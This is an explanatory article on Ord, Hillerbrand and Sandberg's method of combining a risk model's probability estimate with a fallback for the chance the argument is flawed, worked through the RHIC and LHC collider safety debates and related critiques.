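# Mixing a model's risk estimate with a fallback for the case that the model is wrong

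## The formula and what its terms mean

A risk analysis estimates how likely a harmful event is. Analysts usually build a model of how the event could happen and calculate a probability from it. That probability can be wrong, because analysts sometimes misunderstand the physics, leave something out or make arithmetic mistakes. For a common hazard such as a house fire, they can soon find the error by comparing the estimate with past cases. If a catastrophe has never happened, there are no past cases to check against, and a wrong estimate may go unnoticed.

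Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a way to allow for such mistakes. All three worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, and the journal version of their paper (2010) appeared in the *Journal of Risk Research*. Their formula combines the analysts' own probability with another one, which applies if the analysis has gone wrong:

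P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

X is the event in question, and the vertical bar means "given that". An argument is sound if its theory, model and calculations are adequate for the estimate it gives, and flawed otherwise. P(X | sound) is the *model estimate*, the probability that the analysts report. P(flawed) is the *chance of a flaw*, which equals 1 − P(sound). P(X | flawed) is the *fallback*, the probability of X to use if the argument is flawed. P(X) is the *mixed estimate*, the probability of X that the formula gives.

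### A report of one in a billion

Suppose scientists study a possible catastrophe and conclude that its probability is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues think it naive to adopt that number as it stands, because the argument behind it may have a flaw that neither the scientists nor their readers have noticed. Among a billion arguments that all looked watertight, one would expect many to have hidden flaws. The scientists have calculated the probability of the catastrophe "given that their argument is watertight", but a reader wants to know its probability whether or not the argument holds.

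Published estimates give some reason for this caution. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on altered influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both came from the same simple model, which multiplies the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability of a biosecurity failure. The estimates differed by a factor of over ten million, so at least one of them is wrong by a factor of three thousand or more.

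Cautious assumptions do not remove the difficulty. Analysts often choose pessimistic values for the quantities in their model, which is a reasonable response to parameter uncertainty, or doubt about the numbers in a model whose structure is assumed to be right. But if the model leaves out the process that matters, pessimistic values for everything else will not add it. Analysts also cannot fix this by adding a section on their own possible errors. They can allow for the failure of one step, for instance by giving a second argument for the same point. But as Ord and colleagues note, the possibility that the whole argument is wrong calls for a further argument about the original one.

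### Where the formula comes from

Probability can mean the frequency of an event over many repetitions or a degree of belief, which philosophers call a *credence*. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Frequencies are little help with a catastrophe that could happen only once, and Beard and colleagues observe that credence is the dominant reading of probability in the study of existential risk.

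The credence in a claim should equal the sum of the credences in the separate ways it could be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates why with a person whose credence is 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial. If credences set the prices at which people will bet, this person will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true and $30 for one that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one bet pays out, so the person spends $105 to get $100 back. Some philosophers doubt that betting is the right test of belief, but most who work with credences accept the rule.

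A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. A fair die shows a six with probability 1/6. Given that it shows an even number, the probability of a six is 1/3, because six is one of three equally likely even results. In general, the probability of X given E, written P(X | E), is P(X and E) divided by P(E). For the die, this is 1/6 divided by 1/2.

The formula follows in two steps. If X happens, it happens either with the argument sound or with the argument flawed, and never with both. So

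P(X) = P(X and sound) + P(X and flawed).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and sound) equals P(X | sound) × P(sound), and P(X and flawed) equals P(X | flawed) × P(flawed). Adding these gives the formula. It is an instance of the law of total probability, which holds for any set of cases that are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Anyone who accepts the values on the right-hand side must therefore accept the mixed estimate.

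Taking the scientists' number as P(X | sound) requires one assumption from outside the mathematics. The reader must treat a sound analysis as an expert and adopt its answer. Philosophers call rules of this kind deference principles, and they may not hold when one has further evidence. Someone who knows only that a coin is fair should have a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads, but someone who also knows that it will land heads should have a credence of 1. Similarly, the scientists' number is the right model estimate for a reader who has no further evidence about X. Further evidence may call for a different number even if the analysis contains no mistake.

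### Working the example

The report supplies only the model estimate, 10⁻⁹. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid and put the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand. They also suppose that the catastrophe would be most unlikely even if the argument were flawed, and set the fallback at one in a thousand as well. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.000001,

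which is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the number in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the product of the fallback and the chance of a flaw. It follows that if the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed.

These inputs are illustrative, and Ord and colleagues say that accurate values will seldom be available, but their point holds even if the inputs are quite inaccurate. With the fallback at one in a thousand, a reader's estimate can stay within a factor of two of the report's only if the reader believes that at most about one such argument in a million is flawed.

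The effect depends heavily on how low the model estimate is. In the table, the chance of a flaw and the fallback are both one in a thousand, and only the model estimate varies.

| Model estimate | Mixed estimate | Probability that the argument was flawed, if X happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ("impossible") | 1 in a million | 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 1.001 in a million | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 50% |
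| 1 in 10,000 | 1.01 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 10% | 9.99% | 0.001% |

A little algebra shows why. The formula is equivalent to

mixed estimate = model estimate + chance of a flaw × (fallback − model estimate).

Since the fallback lies between 0 and 1, the correction can't be larger than the chance of a flaw. If that chance is one in a thousand, a model estimate of 10% stays between 9.99% and 10.09%, whatever the fallback. A correction of the same size could raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in a thousand, a millionfold increase.

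Ord and colleagues make the same comparison with rounder figures, in which allowing for error might raise an estimate of 0.001% to 0.002%, but one of 10% only to 10.001%. They add 0.001% in both cases and ignore the slight shrinkage from multiplying the model estimate by P(sound). In the last row of the table, that shrinkage is large enough to pull the mixed estimate below the model's. Ord and colleagues consider cases where the model estimate is so low that almost any fallback exceeds it.

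Whether the correction matters also depends on the stakes, because it is tiny in absolute terms. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is negligible, but the same increase in the chance of a billion deaths amounts to a thousand expected deaths.

### What "impossible" means in a report

Scientists sometimes conclude that a catastrophe cannot happen. In the formula, this is P(X | sound) = 0, which means that X is impossible if everything in the argument is right. P(X) can still be above zero, because the argument may be wrong. The first two rows of the table show that "impossible" and "one in a billion" lead to practically the same mixed estimate. Once the model estimate is far below the product of the fallback and the chance of a flaw, lowering it further changes almost nothing. Reducing the mixed estimate then requires showing that a flaw is less likely, or that X is less likely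 if the argument is flawed.

Statisticians have similar, older advice called Cromwell's rule. As Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* states it, the rule is never to give an event a probability of 0 or 1 unless logic alone settles the matter. It is named after Oliver Cromwell, who urged the Scottish church to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Philosophers dispute whether rationality always requires this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who spreads credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin. That person gives zero probability to the coin being perfectly fair, yet is not obviously incoherent. Ord and colleagues do not need the general rule, only that a published argument has an appreciable chance of a flaw and that X has an appreciable chance of happening if there is one.

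### Flawed arguments, false premises and false conclusions

The word "sound" comes from logic, where it has a stricter meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if the truth of its premises would guarantee the truth of its conclusion. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true, so a single false premise makes an argument unsound.

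Risk analysis could not meet that standard, since nearly every model contains simplifications that are strictly false. Ord and colleagues instead ask for *adequate* theories and models, which predict the relevant features of a system as precisely as the question requires. Newtonian mechanics, though false as a complete account of motion, is adequate for many purposes, but not for calculating the orbitals of electrons. An analysis of an asteroid's path might therefore rely on Newtonian mechanics and still be sound in the sense the formula requires. How much error is acceptable depends on the size of the estimate. An approximation that shifts the answer by one in a million is harmless when the estimate is 10%, but makes an estimate of one in a billion useless.

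A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. The encyclopedia's example is an argument that John Paul II must be a pope because he lives at the Vatican and every pope lives there. When he was pope, both premises and the conclusion were true, but the reasoning was bad, because it would also imply that a gardener living at the Vatican is a pope. So finding a flaw in an argument removes a reason to believe its conclusion but doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

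The conclusion of a risk estimate is itself a probability. "The probability of X is one in a billion" can be false even if X never happens, and X can happen even if the estimate was good. Finding a flaw in a safety report therefore does not show that the disaster will occur. The fallback is the probability of the disaster if the report is flawed. Anyone who treats the chance of a flaw as the chance of disaster has in effect set the fallback to 1, which in the worked example would raise the mixed estimate from one in a million to one in a thousand.

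That larger figure is legitimate as an upper limit. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which concerns how courts should handle dangerous experiments, applies the reasoning of Ord and colleagues to a particle collider. It uses a one-in-ten or one-in-a-hundred chance of error as a gauge of the "total ceiling on risk". Calculating this ceiling means assuming the worst about every flawed argument, so the best estimate may be far lower.

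### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Scott Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), posted on the forum LessWrong under the name Yvain, presents a version of the idea that many people outside risk analysis have adopted. He imagines that the forecasters at FiveThirtyEight build an election model that gives the incumbent a better than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. If that were all he knew about the election, Alexander's own confidence in the incumbent would still be well below that figure. Political scientists build models that bear no relation to reality, programmers write bugs, and people posting results online swap the two candidates' numbers, each more often than once in a billion times.

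The model estimate is the confidence *inside* the argument, and the mixed estimate is the confidence *outside* it, which a person should have after considering how far to trust the model. Suppose a model estimates that an incumbent has a one-in-a-billion chance of losing an election. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is flawed and, if it is, would consider the election a toss-up. The mixed estimate of the incumbent's chance of losing is then about 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 200.

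Alexander also infers that an argument trusted to 99% can lower the probability of a conclusion by at most a factor of a hundred, however extreme the number inside it. The formula gives the same limit if the fallback is the probability the reader assigned to the conclusion before meeting the argument, because the mixed estimate cannot fall below the fallback times the chance of a flaw. With a 1% chance of a flaw, that minimum is a hundredth of the earlier probability.

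The most extreme example in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* is from a discussion of creationism. Its author calculated the odds against a living cell's proteins coming together by chance as 10 to the power 4,478,296 to one, and took these as the odds that a creator had made the cell. Alexander grants that the arithmetic is probably right, but the calculation covers only one kind of random assembly, and the author used it as the probability that life could begin in any way without a creator. The same distinction applies to mathematical proofs. Confidence inside a proof is 100%, but confidence from outside depends on the chance that the mathematician made a mistake, and other mathematicians have overturned many proofs that were once accepted.

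A similar separation has since appeared in work on safety cases for advanced AI, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes the probability of safety stated in the claim from the confidence that the supporting argument deserves. Developers can trade one against the other. If they claim that a system poses no cyber risk, the argument may deserve only modest confidence. A claim that the probability of harm above a certain size is at most some percentage is easier to support. Multiplying the stated probability of safety by the confidence in the argument gives a lower bound on the probability that the system is safe. A full estimate also needs a fallback, because the system may be safe even if the argument fails.

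Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their own argument for revising the report's number may also be flawed. They suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance it is, and that readers should in that case take safety reports at face value. The probability for the one-in-a-billion report is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

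## The particle-collider case

Ord and colleagues tried out their formula on particle colliders, which accelerate beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together. Some people feared that one of two colliders might destroy the Earth. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, was built to collide gold nuclei, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, mostly collides protons. Physicists wrote several reports arguing that neither machine would destroy the Earth. The reports gave very low probabilities of disaster, and critics later found mistakes in some of them.

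### Three feared disasters

The fear of *vacuum decay* starts from the idea that empty space has a structure and could exist in more than one state, roughly as water can be liquid or solid. In Brookhaven's safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues explain that a violent enough disturbance might tip our vacuum into a lower-energy state. The change would spread through the universe at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

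A second fear concerned *strange matter*. Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks. Strange matter would also contain strange quarks, and some theorists have suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A small lump of it is called a *strangelet*. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow, perhaps until it had turned the whole planet into a dense ball with a radius of about 100 metres. A positively charged strangelet would gather electrons and stay harmlessly in the surrounding material, like an ordinary nucleus.

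Jaffe and colleagues list four conditions for such a disaster, each of which they thought unlikely. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps must last long enough to do harm, collisions must be able to make those lumps, and the stable lumps must have negative charge.

The third fear was that a collider might make a black hole. Under Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC could not make one, because gravity between individual particles is far too weak. But in some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity is much stronger at very short distances. Physicists expected any such black hole to vanish at once by emitting particles, a process called Hawking radiation, which no experiment has directly observed. Critics worried that a black hole might instead survive, settle inside the Earth and slowly consume it.

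### The cosmic-ray argument

Similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth, and some carry far more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions could cause a disaster, they should have caused one long ago.

In CERN's safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have hit the Earth since it formed. CERN expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of the LHC's two main detectors, so the Earth has been through the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The Sun has been through about a billion, and all the stars in the visible universe about 10³¹.

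The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this argument against vacuum decay in 1983. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had occurred in the part of space and time whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives 2 × 10⁻³⁶, which Jaffe and colleagues reported as an upper limit on the probability that RHIC would destroy the vacuum.

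The Earth's long survival under cosmic rays is weaker evidence that colliders won't make dangerous strangelets or black holes than the number of past collisions suggests, because collider products can move much more slowly. A cosmic ray usually hits something nearly at rest, so whatever the collision makes flies on at great speed. In a collider, the two beams meet head-on, and the products can be almost stationary. A fast strangelet would probably break up when it hit other nuclei, but a slow one might survive. A fast black hole might pass straight through the Earth, while gravity could hold a slow one.

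### A limit from exploding stars

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to close this gap for strangelets. Two cosmic rays sometimes meet nearly head-on in space with nearly equal energies, as the beams do in a collider. Any strangelet produced in such a collision would move slowly, drift among the surrounding gas and eventually become part of a new star, which it would then consume.

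The calculation starts with p, the unknown probability that one collision at RHIC makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. Dar and colleagues used the measured numbers of heavy nuclei in cosmic rays to estimate that collisions over ten billion years would have left about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of space. The gas that forms a star like the Sun fills about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so each new star would contain about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets.

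A star that turned into strange matter would release at least as much energy as a supernova. In a galaxy of 25 billion stars, this would happen about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p times a year. Astronomers observe about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and Dar and colleagues argued that they would have noticed an unexplained excess of 50%. This implies that p is below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, which gives an annual probability of disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁹.

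This figure is an upper limit, so in the formula P(X | sound) is at most 2 × 10⁻⁹. The evidence is equally compatible with a risk of zero. The method gave a much weaker limit for the LHC, which would collide lead nuclei at about 30 times RHIC's energy. Dar and colleagues found that the safety margin shrank by a factor of about 53,000, which puts the limit near one in 10,000 a year. They recommended improving the argument before relying on it for the LHC.

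Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the RHIC argument. If each step has a 10⁻⁴ chance of an error in its modelling or calculation, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰ ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

If errors tend to occur together, the total chance of a flaw is smaller, but it is still at least the 10⁻⁴ chance of an error in a single step, which is 50,000 times the limit on the risk. The flawed case's contribution to the risk is this total multiplied by the fallback. With a 0.3% chance of a flaw, that contribution is less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ only if the fallback is below about one in 1.5 million.

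The 30-step calculation may overstate the problem, because many errors would not matter. Dar and colleagues deliberately chose pessimistic values, such as counting only collisions between very heavy nuclei like lead. If they had assumed that the far more common iron nuclei could make strangelets just as well, their limit would have been about 11 orders of magnitude tighter. An error of a factor of two or even a hundred would leave such an argument adequate for most purposes, though a false assumption about how strangelets behave could ruin it.

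### The flaws that critics found

The physicist Adrian Kent looked for such assumptions in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000). He pointed out that a strangelet might last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. Strangelets made in space would then decay before they reached a star, while one made at RHIC could still do harm. In that case, the supernova rate would provide no evidence about the danger.

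Jaffe and colleagues accepted that this limit fails if strangelets are short-lived. But they also wrote that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions", and they relied mainly on theoretical reasons for thinking that RHIC could not make dangerous strangelets. This is a fair reply to the demand for a limit that holds under every assumption, but it does not give the probability that the theoretical reasons are mistaken, which the formula requires.

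Brookhaven's reviewers had also derived a limit on the risk from the survival of the Moon, where cosmic rays have struck iron-rich soil for billions of years. Kent observed that this limit fails if only collisions between two very heavy nuclei, such as gold, can make dangerous strangelets. Later results from RHIC made iron a more credible stand-in for gold. RHIC collided copper nuclei, which are similar in size to iron nuclei, and Ellis and colleagues report that the same model described the particles from copper and gold collisions.

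Physicists also made mistakes in describing their results. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, which they calculated by dividing one by their upper limit on the annual risk. Kent (2003) called this incorrect in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2004. If the annual risk were exactly at the limit, the chance of destroying the Earth during those 500 million years would be about 63%.

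The first version of the Brookhaven review contained a similar mistake. Its authors described limits as high as one in 10,000 over RHIC's lifetime as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they removed such remarks and said they were not judging what risk was acceptable. Kent believed that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original version, and he knew of no attempt to renew the authorisation.

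Kent also converted the limits into expected deaths. The main limit from Dar and colleagues is 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years, which allows up to 120 expected deaths in a world population of six billion. De Rújula called this multiplication "absurd", but Kent thought that nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. Kent's own paper mistakenly doubled the most pessimistic of the Brookhaven limits, an error he corrected in 2015 after a reader's query.

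Five years after RHIC started running, Tegmark and Bostrom's *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) identified a more basic flaw. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see a surviving Earth even if cosmic disasters were common and had destroyed most planets. The Earth's survival is therefore not good evidence that such disasters are rare.

The supernova argument avoids this problem because it relies on distant stars and planets, whose destruction need not have killed us. Vacuum decay is a harder case, since the destruction would reach us at the same moment as any light that could reveal it. Hut and Rees had relied on the survival of our own region of space, so the figure of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ could no longer be taken at face value.

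Tegmark and Bostrom offered a replacement. If vacuum decay often destroyed regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before destruction became likely. The Earth formed relatively late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They combined this date with estimates of when habitable planets form, and concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural disasters of this kind strike a given place less than once in a billion years. They then used the Brookhaven review's estimate that natural events would trigger such disasters at least a thousand times as often as a collider, which put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year.

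Kent also disputed the correction. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, he objected that the Earth's late formation is informative only about disasters that can strike a region before its planets exist, which black holes and asteroids are not. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the formation date only for vacuum decay, where the reasoning does apply. Kent's other objection, which still has force, is that on the Brookhaven review's most cautious assumptions, natural disasters would be only ten times as frequent as collider disasters, which would weaken the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

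These discoveries showed that capable physicists had published arguments with errors far larger than the probabilities they reported, and that a correction could also contain errors. None of the discoveries showed that RHIC was dangerous.

### Three arguments about black holes

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* recounts how the argument that black holes from colliders posed no danger changed repeatedly. In 1999 physicists gave assurances that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. CERN's 2003 safety report relied on Hawking radiation to eliminate any black holes, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it.

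CERN then sought an argument that would hold even without Hawking radiation. Giddings and Mangano (2008) supplied one in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. Their argument has three stages, each of which matters only if the earlier ones fail.

The argument began with reasons to expect black holes to decay. Hawking's original derivation used some doubtful assumptions, but physicists have since reached the same result in several other ways. More generally, in quantum mechanics an object decays unless a conservation law prevents it, and a black hole made from ordinary particles has no property that would stop it from turning back into them. Its expected lifetime is about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

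Suppose this is wrong and the black holes do not evaporate. Most would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that form them are charged. Charged objects lose energy as they pass through matter, so charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun. Both have survived for billions of years, so charged black holes must be harmless. A danger remains only if black holes can lose their charge without evaporating. The two processes depend on similar quantum principles, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which only the first happens.

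But if black holes are both stable and neutral, those made by cosmic rays could pass through the Earth and the Sun, so the survival of these bodies would no longer be evidence of safety. For this case, Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast a trapped black hole would grow. The growth rate depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger, extra-dimensional form to its ordinary one.

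If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer than the solar system's natural lifetime to consume the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that could destroy white dwarfs, which are very dense stars, in much less than a billion years. Astronomers observe white dwarfs older than that. The two ranges overlap, so every distance falls in at least one. Throughout, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

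The chance that all three arguments fail is

P(decay fails) × P(charge fails | decay fails) × P(stars fail | decay and charge fail),

where "fails" means that the argument does not rule out the danger. The conditional probabilities matter, because one mistake might undermine several arguments. In this case the link between the first two helps. If physicists are wrong about evaporation, they are probably also wrong about how black holes lose charge. The black holes would then stay charged, and the argument from charge would hold.

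Ord and colleagues praised this structure, which makes the whole argument much stronger than any of its parts. But Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which leaves open how likely it is that all three arguments fail and what would happen if they did.

### How small the risk would have to be

Ord and colleagues did not try to fill in those missing numbers. They asked what the numbers would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable. Let *l* be the largest number of expected deaths that society would tolerate from running it. About 6.5 billion people were alive at the time, so an acceptable risk must satisfy

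6.5 × 10⁹ × P(X) ≤ *l*.

Since the mixed estimate cannot fall below the fallback times the chance of a flaw, it follows that

P(X | flawed) × P(flawed) ≤ *l* / (6.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × *l*.

If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the fallback must stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Ord and colleagues thought it bold to put the chance of a flaw much below one in 1,000, but for the sake of argument they assumed one in 10,000. The fallback must then be below 0.15%, or about one in 650. The table gives the largest acceptable fallback for this and some other cases.

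| Chance of a flaw | Limit of 1,000 expected deaths | Limit of 10 expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 650,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 650 | 1 in 65,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 6.5 | 1 in 650 |

The test is lenient in two ways. It counts only people alive today, although the end of the Earth would also prevent all future generations. It also treats a small chance of killing everyone as no worse than the certain loss of the same expected number of lives, though many people would consider it worse.

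There is no agreed value for *l*. Kent guessed that most people would accept no more than about ten certain deaths from an experiment like RHIC. British rules on nuclear waste imply a much stricter standard. They cap the risk of killing a few people at one in a million a year, and applying the same limit on expected deaths to the world population gives a maximum risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

Others have tolerated higher risks. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have halted the first test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere exceeded three in a million. With today's population, that chance would mean tens of thousands of expected deaths. Some physicists proposed accepting any collider risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replied that a natural risk does not justify adding another that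 people could avoid.

Ord and colleagues argued that no plausible set of numbers passed the test without substantial further argument, so the safety report "should not be the final word". They stressed that their own numbers were illustrations, and they did not conclude that the LHC was dangerous or estimate the probability that it would cause a disaster. They asked for an interdisciplinary study of the missing quantities, though they expected the LHC to start without one.

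The weakest part of this reasoning is the fallback. Ord and colleagues say that few people have any idea what it should be, but then require an argument from anyone who would set it below 0.15%. A defender of the LHC could cite Giddings and Mangano, who say that a black hole could threaten the Earth only if several unlikely conditions held, including extra dimensions of the right kind and a failure of Hawking radiation. A mistake in their calculations about white dwarfs would make none of these more likely. Some flaws in the safety argument would therefore leave the probability of disaster very low, while others, such as a basic misunderstanding of quantum theory, might raise it considerably.

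### Would the argument forbid dropping a pencil?

One objection is that if this reasoning is enough to rule out running the LHC, it seems to rule out every other action too. Any argument that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world has some chance of being flawed, and the stakes are just as high.

Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world. *Not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the expected losses from dropping it and not dropping it cancel. Physicists have described specific ways in which running a collider could cause harm, but nothing comparable is known about leaving it switched off.

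The particle physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed made a similar objection when he told the *New York Times* that there was a minuscule chance the LHC might make dragons. Quantum mechanics gives almost any event some tiny probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* calls the comparison a straw man. The critics had pointed to black holes, which some physicists' theories predicted the LHC might produce, not to the general possibility of strange quantum events.

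This reply answers the pencil objection, but it makes the balance of risk and benefit for a collider look more one-sided than it is. Kent acknowledged that research might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and that even a small chance of this could offset some of the risk. A complete comparison would need to include an estimate of that benefit.

### The response from physicists and lawyers

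In print, physicists answered their critics mainly on points of physics. In 2008 the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that dangerous black holes could not be ruled out, and *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), by Giddings and Mangano, responded to some of his points. Settling this dispute over how black holes behave would change P(X | sound) or remove one possible flaw, but it would not show how likely the remaining flaws are.

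In a talk at the Future of Humanity Institute, Mangano mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a particular white dwarf would have survived if the laws of physics allowed the LHC to make dangerous black holes. The star's survival is strong evidence against such laws, but the chance that the calculation is wrong is surely greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

CERN's public statements did not allow for that possibility. Its chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, told the *New Yorker* that officials had instructions to describe the probability as zero. John Ellis later called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion" because the cosmic-ray argument always settled the matter, though he added that the public had a right to see the case made. Both men may have been right about the physics, but reviewers who are certain of the outcome are less likely to find a mistake.

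Opponents of the LHC also went to court. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed one lawsuit in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, and CERN has legal immunity in Switzerland and France, where the machine stands. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, examined what a judge should do if such a case reached a decision on its merits. Courts normally weigh the likelihood and size of a harm against the cost of preventing it, but that method breaks down when the alleged harm is the end of the world. The judge would also struggle to find a neutral expert, since nearly everyone who understands the physics has a career in the field.

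Johnson proposed that the judge assess the people and the reasoning behind a safety report instead of redoing the physics. The judge would consider whether the underlying theory might be defective, whether the scientific work might be faulty, whether the scientists had been credulous or neglectful, and whether they had reasons to be biased. In the formula's terms, all four questions concern the chance of a flaw.

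*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) uses Ord and colleagues' argument to develop this approach. Long and complicated reasoning deserves more suspicion because it requires more judgements that bias could influence. Courts should also compare what scientists say in defence of an experiment with what they say elsewhere. On this view, the LHC report gives some grounds for caution, since four of its five authors worked in CERN's own theory division. Such evidence can help a court judge whether the report is reliable, but it is little help in working out what would happen if the report were wrong.

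### What running the colliders has shown

The LHC began high-energy collisions in 2010, and no disaster has followed. Its first run reached 8 TeV (trillion electronvolts). After two years of work, CERN restarted it in 2015 at 13 TeV, close to its design energy of 14 TeV. A third run began in 2022 at 13.6 TeV, and CERN scheduled it to end in mid-2026 before a shutdown of several years for an upgrade.

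The LHC's safe record is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If the LHC had a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the Earth in each year of operation, it would still have a 98.5% chance of running safely for 15 years. At one in a billion, that chance would be almost exactly 100%. A safe record therefore barely helps to distinguish these two risks, although the first is a million times larger. It would be strong evidence against an annual risk of 50%, but Tegmark and Bostrom's point applies here too, because nobody would be left to record a failure.

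Some disasters would also take a long time to appear. In the six-dimensional theories that Giddings and Mangano considered, a stable black hole might take tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth. One trapped in 2010 would have had no noticeable effect yet, so the evidence against this possibility still comes from old stars.

Colliders can test the physics used in the safety arguments, and a successful test can make a flaw in those arguments less likely. This is better evidence than another year without a disaster, which adds almost nothing. Ellis and colleagues compared making a strangelet in a heavy-ion collision to making an ice cube in a furnace, because the collision reaches more than a trillion degrees. Measurements at RHIC closely matched this account, and Ellis and colleagues predicted that about a thousand heavy-ion collisions at the LHC would be enough for a first test there.

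## The chance that the argument is flawed

In their worked examples, Ord and colleagues use illustrative figures of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 for the chance that an argument is flawed. A better figure has to come from evidence about how and how often arguments fail.

### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually distinguish model uncertainty from parameter uncertainty. Ord and colleagues found this too crude because it leaves out arithmetic mistakes and errors in the science behind the model, so they divide an argument into three parts. The *theory* is the general background, such as a law of physics or just the accepted practice of a field. The *model* applies the theory to a particular case, and the *calculation* works out what the model implies.

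Someone estimating the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth might use Newtonian mechanics as the theory. Before doing the calculation, they have to build a model by choosing values for positions, velocities and masses, and by deciding whether to include the other planets and whether the asteroid's internal structure matters.

Write T for "the theory is adequate", M for "the model is adequate" and C for "the calculation is correct". The argument is sound only if all three hold, so

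P(sound) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C | T and M).

Ord and colleagues assume that people are as likely to calculate correctly from a bad theory or model as from a good one. The last term then becomes simply P(C):

P(sound) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, and the model and the calculation each have a 99% chance, then P(sound) is 97.9% and the chance of a flaw is 2.1%.

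The assumption about calculations is only approximately true. People tend to recheck a surprising answer and accept one they expected, so a calculation error that makes a bad model's result look normal has a good chance of going unnoticed. The probability that the model is adequate must still be conditional on the theory, because a model built on a bad theory is unlikely to be adequate.

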